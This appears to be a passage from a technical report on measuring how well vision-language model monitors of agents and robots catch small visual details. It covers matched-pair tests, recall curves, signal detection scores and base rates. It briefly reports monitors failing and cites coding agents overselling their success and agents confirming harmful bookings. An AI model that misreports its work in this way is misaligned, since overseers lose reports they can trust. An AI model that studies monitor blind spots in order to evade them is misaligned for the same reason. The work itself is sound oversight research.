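|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

The models did well when they could tell the outcome from where an object had moved. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that the evidence for this occupies a few dozen pixels in an image of the robot's whole workspace.

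In a sample of its written reasoning, Gemma 4 tended to assume success when the picture was unclear. In one case, its reasoning raised the question of whether a toy was inside a drawer or only at its opening, but never resolved it, and the model reported success. In another, a robot had failed to pick up some grapes. They seemed to be between the gripper's jaws from one camera, and the model relied on that view even though two others showed them still on the table. The model's reasoning was longer for wrong answers than for right ones, so too little reasoning doesn't explain the errors.

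Sun and colleagues attributed the leniency of the judges in OSReward to trust in the agent's own account. The leniency in FailBench is similar, but the robots there gave no account of their work. A monitor can evidently be too lenient without a misleading account, so removing the agent's text may not make it strict enough.

Cropping raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score slightly, from 0.773 to 0.797. The model chose the part of the scene that would show the outcome, then judged the attempt from that part alone. This corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The gain was over 10 points in one set of simulated scenes but only about two on the assembly tasks.

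A further test suggests that the crop helped mainly by removing distractions. With Gemma 4 as the judge, blacking out everything outside the chosen region raised the average from 0.768 to 0.784, and cropping raised it to 0.787. Enlarging the crop to the size of the original frame gave only 0.774. The differences are small, but they fit the argument about load better than the one about tokens. No crop can show a contact point that the gripper hides. A force sensor could register the contact directly, as a database records a payment, but FailBench didn't give the models such data.

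### Readings that change over time

Pressure gauges are a physical counterpart of the amount field, because the position of a thin needle can show whether a machine is safe. Recent models read gauges well in still images. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, report that Google DeepMind's robotics model read 86% of instruments correctly, and 93% when it could zoom in and run code to measure proportions. Its predecessor read 23% correctly.

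Moving needles are much harder to read. For *Lost in Motion* (2026), Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues filmed three measuring instruments as a machine moved their indicators steadily up, down, or up and then down. They gave 54 such videos to GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A model passed if its average error was within 5% of the instrument's range and its readings followed the true values closely over time. GPT-5.4 passed in two settings with one instrument, and every other combination of model, instrument and setting failed.

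The models often repeated one reading while the needle moved, or gave runs of repeated values separated by sudden jumps. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models worked from a few snapshots instead of following the motion. The models read a digital stopwatch in the video almost perfectly, so misreading the time doesn't explain the errors.

The two results are compatible because they come from different models and tasks. The video task also required a long series of readings, and models can lose their place in long outputs, as some did with the coloured grids. The task is easier for a monitor that only has to detect when the needle enters the red zone. An operator could have it read separate still frames and let ordinary software track the values, although neither study tested this.

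### Adding a detector to a VLM

A specialised object detector is fast and can be accurate, but someone has to choose its categories and collect labelled examples in advance. A VLM can look for a hazard described in a sentence. *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification* (2026) combined the two. Adil, Ahmed and colleagues trained a detector to find workers and ten kinds of heavy machinery, then gave the VLM the full picture and added the detected positions to its instructions. The VLM had to report four kinds of hazard: missing protective equipment, risk of falling, risk of being struck or crushed, and unsafe surroundings such as exposed wires.

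The study tested six small VLMs on 1,833 site images. The table shows the two with the highest combined scores. Recall for Qwen3-VL 4B is calculated from its published precision and F1.

| Model | Precision, VLM alone | Precision, with detector | Recall, VLM alone | Recall, with detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.5% | 60.1% | 57.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 27.1% | 58.4% | about 60% | about 38% |

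With the detector, a much larger share of the alarms were correct, but the models missed more hazards. At these rates, Gemma 3 alone would catch 570 of every 1,000 hazards and raise about 1,760 false alarms. With the detector, it would catch 437 and raise about 290 false alarms. A site manager who would otherwise ignore the alarms might well prefer the second system. The additional missed hazards would make it a bad choice for a monitor meant to prevent rare, severe accidents.

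Adil and colleagues attribute the lower recall to the instructions, which directed the models towards the detected workers and machines. The detector had no category for helmets, harnesses or loose wires, so it couldn't direct the models to those small details. The published scores combine all four kinds of hazard and don't separate large objects from small ones, so they can't show how often the system failed to notice that a worker had no helmet.

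The labels may also make the results look better than they are. GPT-4o drafted them and one trained person corrected them, so a small hazard that both overlooked would not count as a miss. But people miss hazards too, and Sahraoui cites estimates that up to 57% of hazards on construction sites go unrecognised.

The detector took 2.5 milliseconds per image, but the whole system processed about one image every 2.4 seconds. A worker could step under a load and out again between two images. An operator could run the detector on every frame and call the VLM only when a person comes near a machine, but that would again miss hazards that the detector has no category for.

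The detector found 88.4% of the workers and machines in its own test images, while the VLMs found a far smaller share of hazards. But finding an excavator is easier than deciding whether it endangers someone, so this gap doesn't show that detectors are better monitors. A fair comparison would test both systems on the same hazards, including some the detector had never been trained on.

Detectors that accept text prompts, such as YOLOE, can search for new objects without new training. However, Kafkasyali and colleagues had to set a separate confidence threshold for each kind of object, and preparing the robot for new prompts took about 30 minutes. A prompt that names an object, such as "bottle", also doesn't describe hazards that depend on how objects relate, such as a worker standing behind a reversing truck, and many hazards are of this kind.

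Training a VLM for one kind of monitoring doesn't guarantee better results either. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM on a large set of artificially created mistakes to detect robot failures, and report that adding it to a control system raised robots' success rates. In FailBench, their model scored 0.627, compared with 0.629 for the general model it was built from. It beat the general model on the two test sets from its own developers, but without those two it scored 0.596 against 0.639.

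A second specialist model, RoboFAC-7B, correctly labelled all 30 failures in one test set, but it also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. As a monitor, it would have perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 93%. Its developers had reported about 81% accuracy on a test set in which about 80% of the attempts were failures.

None of these studies covers defects on a production line, such as a scratch on a metal casing. A factory can keep the camera's distance, the lighting and the normal appearance of the product nearly constant, which should suit a trained detector. A VLM would be more useful for defects that nobody anticipated, but the results from robots and construction sites can't show how many it would find.

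### Unsafe objects and unsafe actions

Most of this evidence concerns objects or the state of a scene, not what somebody is doing. SAFARI's robot looked for things lying on the ground or fixed to a tank. The construction study used single photographs. Even when a photograph clearly shows where every object is, it may not show whether the excavator beside a worker is parked or about to swing round, and so whether the worker is in danger.

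FailBench uses recordings of actions, but the models judged only whether the robot completed its task. A robot that put a cup on the shelf but struck someone's hand on the way would count as a success. The models also judged each attempt only after it had ended, too late for anyone to stop the robot.

Graesser and Xu come closer with a test based on real injury reports, in which models had to identify risks in written scenarios and videos. They report that Google DeepMind's robotics models did 10% better than Gemini 3.0 Flash on the videos and 6% better on the text. They don't give recall or false-alarm rates, or say how large the decisive detail was in the frame. An operator therefore can't infer from the improvement how often such a model would miss a hand near a blade.

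## How to test a monitor on small details

None of these studies follows a small detail all the way from the image to a monitor's decision to flag an action, but together they contain most of the parts of such a test. The complete test is a proposal that nobody appears to have run yet. The table of answer patterns, the ceiling in the recall curve and the plan for the payment page are also proposals.

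### Pairs that differ in one detail

The test needs matched pairs. An operator could code two copies of the payment page, one correct and one with "4800.00" in the amount field instead of "480.00", and keep the instruction, the history and the proposed click the same. The monitor has probably reacted to the amount if it flags only the faulty page, but not if it flags both. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) similarly pairs each harmful task with a harmless one that differs in one fact.

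The correct answer should come from the code or a log, because another model might overlook the same faint ticks as the monitor. DiffSpot takes the answer from the record of the edit, and SEAM uses its server log to check whether an agent confirmed the harmful booking.

Code can still be wrong about what is visible. *DiffSpot* discarded 475 candidate pairs for faults such as missing fonts and elements that ran off the bottom of the screen. For *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang and colleagues had two people check the answers against the screenshots alone. The checkers confirmed 94% of the answers about web text but only 83% to 88% of those about desktop icons. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, the software that drew the symbols dropped their lightest strokes at small sizes. A thin tick could disappear in the same way, so someone should look at a sample of pages at every size. It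 is also worth planting faults in the test material, as Zhou and colleagues did, to make sure that the automatic checks catch them.

The correct page in each pair tests for false alarms. The operator should add pages with harmless differences, such as a new date or an unusually large but correct amount, because a monitor that flags anything unfamiliar would otherwise score too well. On some invoices, $4800.00 should be the correct amount, so that the monitor can't detect the fault from the number alone.

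### Three questions for each page

The operator then asks three questions about every page, each in a separate request:

- **Crop question:** the model receives only the amount field and has to say what it reads.
- **Open question:** the model receives the whole screenshot and the user's instruction, and lists anything on the page that the instruction doesn't account for. The question doesn't mention amounts or tick boxes.
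- **Verdict:** the monitor runs exactly as it would in use, and answers "flag" or "allow".

The requests have to be separate because a question can change what a model does next. Zhou and colleagues paused agents on the page before the final click and asked whether the action should go ahead. Asking lowered the rate of harmful confirmations by about 5 points without reasoning and 12 with it.

Separate questions can show whether a monitor's errors come from reading the page or from judging what it read. Zhou and colleagues also showed models the pages from SEAM's tasks and asked what was recorded about the person, whether anything should stop the booking, and whether to proceed. The models reported the recorded fact correctly in 84% to 95% of tasks. Without reasoning, however, they answered "stop" for only 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks, and for 38% to 44% of the harmless ones, so most of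 those errors must have come after reading the page. With reasoning, they answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the harmless ones.

For 81% to 89% of the harmful bookings that the reasoning models made as agents, they had answered "stop" when asked. A monitor's answer to a similar question may predict its verdict just as poorly, so the test has to use the monitor's real instructions and inputs.

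A model should pass the crop question only if it is right about both pages in a pair, because a model that always answers "ticked" would be right about every faulty page and wrong about every correct one. Software can score the crop answers by comparing text, or the model can choose from shuffled options, as in Zhang and colleagues' test. A person or a language model has to score the open answers. In DiffSpot, three language models used as scorers ranked the 13 VLMs in the same order.

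The combination of answers on the faulty page suggests where the failure lies:

| Crop question | Open question | Verdict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Missed | Allow | The model can't read the detail at this size |
| Right | Missed | Allow | The model can read the detail but doesn't find it on the full page |
| Right | Found | Allow | The monitor misjudges what the detail means |
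| Right | Found | Flag | No failure |
| Right or wrong | Missed | Flag | The monitor guessed, or used other evidence such as the action history |

The crop should keep the full screenshot's scale, so that the detail spans the same number of tokens and only its surroundings disappear. With Gemini models, the operator would have to pad the crop with blank space to keep its scale, as Shi and colleagues did. If the model misreads the crop, the operator can test an enlarged crop from the original screenshot to see whether the detail merely had too few tokens.

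If the model reads a detail correctly in a crop but misses it on the full page, the tester can show it the full screenshot again and ask about the detail directly, for example "Is the 'save as default' box ticked?" If the model answers correctly, it could read the box but hadn't looked for it, and a checklist in the monitor's instructions may be enough. If it answers wrongly, the rest of the page is interfering, and the monitor needs a smaller region of the screenshot.

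A single page proves little, because a model may answer differently the next time, as the judges in OSReward sometimes did. Counts over many pairs are more useful. Suppose that in 100 tick-box pairs the model fails the crop question in 8, passes it but misses the box on the full page in 47, finds the box but allows the payment in 12, and flags the payment in 33. Of the 67 misses, better judgement could then recover at most about 12, while helping the model find the box could recover up to 47.

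### Changing one thing at a time

If the busier test pages also have smaller text, the operator can't tell whether load or size caused a drop in recall. Shi and colleagues varied the two separately in their artificial images. They changed the size by scaling the whole scene without changing its contents, and changed the load by adding symbols while keeping the image and the symbols the same size. Qwen3-VL's recall fell from 1.00 with two targets to 0.22 with 96, although each symbol still spanned 1.25 tokens.

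Adding thin grey lines as clutter, up to 640 per megapixel, had no clear effect on any of the eight models tested, so an operator should add clutter in the form of fields, boxes and buttons rather than decoration. The operator should also score each type of detail separately, because an average could hide a monitor that reads amounts well but misses every tick.

To calculate tokens per object, an operator needs to know how the model resizes images, and the documentation may be incomplete. Shi and colleagues sent blank images of various sizes and checked how many tokens the provider billed. They found that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 accepted more than 8,000 patches by default, which OpenAI's documentation had not mentioned when they began.

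### Reading a minimum size from a recall curve

Recall usually rises with the number of tokens per object (S). Shi and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to recall against the logarithm of S and read off the value of S at which a model finds half the targets. A standard logistic curve levels off at 100%, but a monitor's recall may never reach that level because the monitor can misjudge a detail it reads perfectly. In a related test that required both recall and precision of 90%, Qwen3-VL fell short even at 2.8 tokens per object, the largest size tried.

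A curve with a ceiling allows for this:

*R*(*S*) = *F* + (*C* − *F*) / (1 + (*h* / *S*)^*k*)

*R* is recall and *C* is its ceiling. *F* is the false-alarm rate, since a monitor flags about that share of faulty pages even when the fault is too small to see. The size *h* is where recall is halfway between *F* and *C*, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. The operator takes *F* from the correct pages and uses statistical software to find the values of *C*, *h* and *k* that make the observed verdicts most probable. Setting *R* to 0.9 and solving for *S* gives the size needed for 90% recall:

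*S*₉₀ = *h* × ((0.9 − *F*) / (*C* − 0.9))^(1/*k*)

Suppose *F* is 0.02, *C* is 0.96, *h* is 0.4 and *k* is 3. Then *S*₉₀ is 0.4 × (0.88 / 0.06)^(1/3), or about 0.98. Assuming a ceiling of 100% instead would give 0.83, which is too small for this monitor. On a Claude model with 28-pixel tokens, 0.98 tokens is about 27 pixels, so a detail that reaches the model 16 pixels wide would need to be about 70% larger. If *C* is 0.9 or less, the formula has no solution, and enlarging the detail will not produce 90% recall.

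The tested sizes have to include some where the monitor mostly fails and some where it mostly succeeds. In Shi and colleagues' main comparison, four of the eight models already found about half the targets or more at the smallest size, so they had to extrapolate the curves. For the newest models, they used a simpler rule that assumes no particular curve and takes the smallest tested size at which recall and precision are both at least 90% and remain so at every larger size. The estimate of 0.76 for Gemini 3.8 came from only 12 basic scenes and had a 90% interval from 0.58 to 1.63. An operator choosing a size for a real monitor would be safer choosing one near the top of such an interval.

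### Whether the verdict survives a change of image

A monitor's verdict shouldn't depend on the width of the browser window. Schild and de Melo propose two scores for this kind of stability. The area under the scaling curve (AUSC) takes only the cases that a model gets right at the original size and averages the share it still gets right as the image changes. The prediction variance score (PVS) is the share of initially wrong answers that a particular change makes right.

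With *M* altered versions, and *A*ⱼ as the share still correct in version *j*:

AUSC = [(*A*₁ + *A*₂)/2 + (*A*₂ + *A*₃)/2 + … + (*A*ₘ₋₁ + *A*ₘ)/2] / (*M* − 1)

Suppose a monitor judges 120 of 200 payment pages correctly, and the operator then enlarges all 200 screenshots by three different amounts.

| Enlargement | Still correct, of 120 | Newly correct, of 80 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
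| 1.5 times | 114 (0.95) | 6 (0.075) | 60% |
| 2 times | 102 (0.85) | 18 (0.225) | 60% |
| 3 times | 96 (0.80) | 24 (0.30) | 60% |

AUSC is [(0.95 + 0.85)/2 + (0.85 + 0.80)/2] / 2, or about 0.86, and the average PVS is 0.20. Accuracy stays at 60% throughout, so it does not show that tripling the size reversed the verdict on 48 pages.

The operator should calculate the scores separately for each kind of change. Pixtral had an AUSC of 0.89 when Schild and de Melo enlarged images, but only 0.51 to 0.52 when they added white space along one dimension.

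Both scores measure stability rather than quality, so a monitor that flags every page would have a perfect AUSC of 1 and a PVS of 0. Schild and de Melo read a high PVS as a sign that a model can answer but the image format hinders it. That inference is weaker for a monitor with only two possible answers, because any change to a wrong verdict makes it right. Schild and de Melo recommend using at least 75 initially correct and 75 initially wrong cases, and comparing scores only between models tested on the same sample.

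### Better detection or more flags

A monitor can raise its recall by flagging more actions, without reading the page any better. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a VLM assesses damaged buildings, points out that this can also raise accuracy on a test with many dangerous cases, even when the model's ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones stays the same or gets worse.

Signal detection theory separates the two. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains it, an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold. The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average evidence in cases with a signal and in cases without one, measured in units of the spread:

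d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the same as recall. The function *z* turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. A monitor with 84% recall and a 16% false-alarm rate therefore has a d′ of about 2, and one that flags both kinds of page equally often has a d′ of 0. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses d′ to measure how well models can tell whether two pictures show the same animal. Its conversion table matches a d′ of 1 to 69% accuracy on a balanced test, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%.

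For Gemini 3.1 Pro in DiffSpot, *z*(0.407) is −0.24 and *z*(0.016) is −2.14, so d′ is about 1.9. The last column below estimates each model's recall if its threshold were set to match Gemini's false-alarm rate, assuming that the evidence follows two bell curves with the same spread.

| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | Estimated recall at 1.6% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 1.6% | 1.9 | 41% |
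| Kimi K2.5 | 36.4% | 12.8% | 0.8 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.2% | 0.4% | 2.2 | 51% |

Claude Opus 4.7 has the lowest recall of the three and the highest d′, because it reported a change only when the evidence was strong. Kimi K2.5 reported changes much more freely, so it had more hits than Opus but 32 times as many false alarms. Kimi's low d′ is fairly solid, but the order of Opus and Gemini is not, because Opus raised only two false alarms on 500 unchanged pairs. With four, its d′ would have been about 1.9, the same as Gemini's.

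When a model raises no false alarms, d′ becomes infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of unchanged cases, and likewise adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of changed cases. With this correction, Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct gets a d′ of about 1.5, well above Kimi's, although it found only 5.1% of the changes. A monitor that catches one fault in 20 is of little use, so an operator should always report recall alongside d′.

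DiffSpot's figures also fit the d′ formula imperfectly, because its models had to name the change. Only a description of the right change counts as a hit on a changed pair, while any reported change counts as a false alarm on an unchanged pair. A model that reports an imaginary change on every pair would therefore have no hits and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, with 9.7% recall and 22.2% false alarms, has a d′ of −0.5, probably because many of its reports on changed pairs described the wrong thing, not because real changes made it less likely to report one. d′ suits a monitor's verdict better, because "flag" means the same on both pages of a pair. The operator should still read a sample of the monitor's stated reasons, since it can flag the right page for the wrong fault.

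An operator can also plot d′ against size. If a monitor only raises its threshold for flagging on small images, its recall will fall but its d′ won't. *GeoContext* (2026) similarly tests whether VLMs accept false claims about a location, and calculates d′ at different distances between the true location and the false one.

### A plan for the payment page

The payment page already has three details to test. A fourth could be an unlabelled icon that makes the payment repeat every month, since models may do worse with things that have no common name.

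| What varies | Levels |
|---|---|
| Detail | An extra zero in the amount; one wrong letter in the recipient; a ticked "save as default" box; a repeat-payment icon |
| Tokens per object | 0.15, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 |
| Load | 5, 20 and 60 fields, boxes and buttons on the page |
| Pairs for each combination | 100 |

This gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 100 = 4,800 pairs, or 9,600 pages. The size should be that of the part that differs, such as the tick rather than the box around it, or the letter rather than the whole name. Even at the greatest enlargement, an 8-pixel letter on an 800 by 600 pixel form spans at most about 0.8 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5, so the test page would need larger type than a bank normally uses. Gemini 4 would also need a smaller form, because even a 24-pixel detail would span only about one token.

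The open question and the verdict require 19,200 requests. The crops are the same at every load, so they add only 3,200 more. If every full page used Opus 5.5's maximum of 4,784 tokens, the full-page images would cost about $370. The crops, the instructions and the model's answers would add to that.

The standard error of recall in one combination is:

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a monitor's measured recall is 50% on 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so its true recall for pages of that kind probably lies between 40% and 60%. At 90% recall, the standard error is 3 points. If two combinations used unrelated pages and both had recall near 50%, a difference of less than about 14 points between them could easily be chance.

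Using the same 100 basic pages in every combination makes comparisons more precise, because the operator can look only at the pages where the verdict changed. Zhou and colleagues compare the versions of their tasks this way. But reusing pages means that the 4,800 pairs are not independent tests. Treating the 1,200 pairs for one detail as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points, but the real figure could be close to 5 if some basic pages are easy at every size and load and others are always hard. To allow for this, the operator can repeatedly draw 100 basic pages at random, with repeats, and recalculate the result each time, much as Shi and colleagues did with their scenes.

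Four sizes are also barely enough to fit a curve with three unknown values. The operator could assume that the steepness *k* is the same at all three loads for a given detail, which leaves seven unknowns for 12 measurements. More sizes would be better if the budget allows.

A pilot can narrow down the choice of model first. DiffSpot repeatedly drew ten pairs per combination from its results, and the best model still came first at least 99.5% of the time. The full ranking needed about 80 pairs per combination to stabilize. Ten pairs for each combination on the payment page would total 480, which is enough to rule out a weak model but too few to set a minimum size, because the standard error in each combination would be about 16 points.

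The operator should write and adjust the monitor's instructions using pages that are not in the test. Otherwise, the instructions may fit the test pages too closely, for example by mentioning every kind of fault in them, and the scores will overstate how well the monitor catches faults that nobody thought to include. Shi and colleagues reserved six drawings for writing their prompt and left them out of the main results.

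## What test scores allow one to claim about a deployed monitor

A test on matched pairs produces a recall figure for each type of detail at each size. Customers and managers will usually want one number, such as "the monitor catches 90% of unsafe actions". Even if that number is correct, one can infer little from it about whether the monitor will notice the ticked box on the payment page.

### What an average hides

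Suppose that 90% of the unsafe actions in a test are obvious, such as deleting a folder the user wanted to keep, and the monitor flags 95% of them. The other 10% turn on a small detail, and it flags 40% of those. Its overall recall is:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895

Out of 1,000 unsafe actions, the monitor misses 45 of the 900 obvious ones and 60 of the 100 that can be recognized as unsafe only from a small detail. The small-detail cases account for more than half of the misses. A monitor that missed all 100 of them would still score 0.855, only four points below this monitor's 0.895.

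The average also holds only for the test's mix of cases. If a better agent avoided most obvious mistakes but still sometimes chose the wrong payee, small-detail errors might make up half of its unsafe actions. The same monitor's recall would then be 0.675.

An average score can hide differences between easy and hard cases, and between platforms. The best judge in OSReward lost 20 points on the hard set. When Sun and colleagues compared judges with the checking programs of three older benchmarks, the best judges came close to 90% agreement on phone tasks and within about six points of that on web tasks, but fell well short on desktop tasks. Although the checking programs also make mistakes, an operator of a desktop monitor would learn little from an average over all three platforms.

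Separate scores need enough cases in each class. A test with 100 unsafe actions in the mix above would contain only ten small-detail cases. If the monitor caught four of them, its true recall on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

### When unsafe actions are rare

Unsafe cases are usually common in tests but may be very rare in live use. Suppose 100 of every million actions are unsafe, and the monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

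| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe actions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,079 | 989,921 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 80 / 10,079, or about 0.8%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this the "base-rate trap" and gives the general formula:

precision = *s* × *π* / (*s* × *π* + *q* × (1 − *π*))

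Here *s* is recall, *q* is the false-alarm rate and *π* is the share of all actions that are unsafe.

A human reviewer would have to open about 126 flags to find one real problem. At two minutes each, the 10,079 flags would take about 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks. If the agent had to wait for the reviewer, it would also stop needlessly about 10,000 times.

For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one in 12,500 safe actions. The operator could require stronger evidence before the monitor flags an action, but the monitor would then miss more unsafe actions.

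The right value of *π* depends on what the operator counts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts of real coding-agent sessions and found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of sessions. At that rate, the same monitor would have a precision of about 59%. But a session contains many actions, so the rate per action could be far lower. The 1.8% also depends on the accuracy of the study's own judges. If they wrongly flagged 1% of the good sessions, the true rate would be about 1%.

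### What zero misses can show

A monitor may catch every unsafe case in its test. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 / *n*

For 300 cases, the limit is about 1%. A monitor that misses one unsafe action in 150 would still pass the test without a miss about 13% of the time.

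Only unsafe cases count towards *n* for misses, so adding thousands of safe pages doesn't lower the limit on the miss rate. The same formula gives the limit on the false-alarm rate when *n* is the number of safe pages. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.008% would take about 37,500 independent safe pages without a false alarm.

Near-duplicate pages make a test score weaker evidence. Suppose that the 300 unsafe pages consist of ten page designs, each in 30 versions with different names and amounts. If the monitor always gets the same result on all 30 versions of a design, the test contains only ten independent cases. If the results are only partly correlated, a standard correction from survey statistics estimates the number of independent cases by dividing the number of pages by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions per design and *ρ* is the correlation between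 their results.

| Correlation within a design | Equivalent independent cases | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The correction is approximate, and the operator can't estimate the correlation from a test without misses, because every page has the same result. The operator could estimate it by testing smaller versions of the details, at sizes where the monitor starts to fail. Using 300 different designs would avoid most of the problem.

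The limit also does not hold if a developer rewrites the instructions after each miss and reruns the same 300 pages until the monitor passes.

Having no known misses in live use is even weaker evidence. In the example of a million actions, the 20 missed ones are among the 989,921 that the monitor let through, or about one in 49,500. An auditor who checked 10,000 of those at random would have an 18% chance of finding at least one.

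OpenAI uses monitors that read its agents' reasoning and tool use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, the company acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the monitors' false-negative rates on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks alongside audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents and simulations have the advantage that the tester knows which cases are unsafe.

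### Repeated looks and several models

An operator could try to compensate for low recall by querying the monitor three times about the same action. If the monitor detects a small detail 40% of the time and its three answers are independent, it misses the detail all three times with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and detects it at least once in 78.4% of cases.

The gain depends entirely on that independence. If the tick is too faint for the model in one request, it will probably be too faint in the next two, and recall stays at 40%. Real monitors may fall between these two cases, for example by catching the detail 70% of the time on half of the pages and 10% on the rest.

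| Three looks with an average recall of 40% | Recall if any one flag counts | Recall if two of three must flag |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent, 40% on every page | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 70% on half of the pages, 10% on the others | 62.2% | 40.6% |
| Always the same answer | 40.0% | 40.0% |

A majority vote lowers recall in the first row because, when a monitor is usually wrong about a detail, the majority of its answers is wrong even more often than a single answer. The vote does reduce false alarms. With three independent answers, a false-alarm rate of 1% falls to 0.03% under a majority vote but rises to 3% if any one flag is enough.

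OSReward suggests that the errors of different models are far from independent. If its three best judges, each right about 90% of the time, had made independent errors, a majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time. Instead, the vote was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge, and it cost several times as much.

Sun and colleagues also measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.71 among the top judges. Kappa alone is weaker evidence of shared errors than the vote, because accurate judges agree whenever both are right. Two judges with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would have a kappa of about 0.64 on these runs. Choosing the second model from another company would not help much either, since average kappa was 0.731 within a model family and 0.709 between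 families.

At least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict on 99% of the runs, but a pool with one judge that always answers "success" and another that always answers "fail" would reach 100%. Sun and colleagues note that voting can't show which judge to trust on a given run.

Repeated checks by one judge are not fully independent either, since only 6% to 9% of verdicts changed in the OSReward reruns. Repeating the check does catch some misses. When Sun and colleagues trained their own judge, they collected failed runs that it accepted in its default answer but rejected in some repeated attempts. They don't report what share of its misses these runs made up.

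Text judges show a similar pattern. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) finds that language model judges and another kind of judge, typed decision models, change their verdicts on the same prompts. It also cites Rao and Callison-Burch, who found that where one typed decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, about 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer. This may be because some items are hard for any model, but the comparison with human judgements that could settle this is missing.

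A second look is more likely to help if it uses new evidence, such as an enlarged crop or the page structure. An operator can also send every case on which the models disagree to a person, but this will not catch a detail that all the models miss. The operator should test any combination as a whole on the same matched pairs and report the measured recall, not a figure calculated from the separate scores.

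### Rare targets in human and machine search

People often miss rare things, and fewer than 1% of the flags in the example above are real, so reviewers may dismiss some of the real ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. If reviewers dismissed 30% of the 80 real flags, they would stop only 56 of the 100 unsafe actions. The 30% is only illustrative here, because reviewers know where to look when a flag comes with a stated reason.

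*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people are much less willing to answer "present", but their ability to tell a target from a non-target does not reliably change. This reluctance was greater when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. With rare targets, that feedback mostly confirms that no target was there.

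The size of the effect is uncertain. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials. Few experiments went below 1%, where a monitor's flag rate might be.

No study appears to have tested whether VLMs also miss more when targets are rare. Two recent studies gave VLMs classic visual search tasks, but when the task was to say whether a target was present, both studies included one in half of the displays. They do show that VLMs can strongly favour one answer even when both answers are correct equally often.

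Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, had 1,250 people and three small Google models look for a plain yellow square or cube among up to 255 other shapes. The models made most errors in roughly the same conditions as people did. But when the other shapes differed from the target only in surface texture, the models missed about half of the targets in the fullest displays and almost never reported one that wasn't there. When the other shapes were a mixture of three coloured kinds, the models tended to answer "present" instead.

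*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested larger models. GPT-4o and o4-mini did no better than guessing when asked to find a red T among 31 red Ls and black Ts, and nearly all of their errors were misses. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time. But in a different task, Opus reported a tilted bar in 49 of 100 displays that contained only vertical bars. A model's bias toward misses or false alarms on one type of detail is therefore a poor guide to its bias on another.

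The human effect may not carry over to a monitor that handles each action in a new request. Such a monitor has no record that its last 10,000 pages were safe, so its recall shouldn't depend on how rare unsafe pages are, if the pages themselves are alike. It could still have learned from its training or instructions that unsafe actions are rare.

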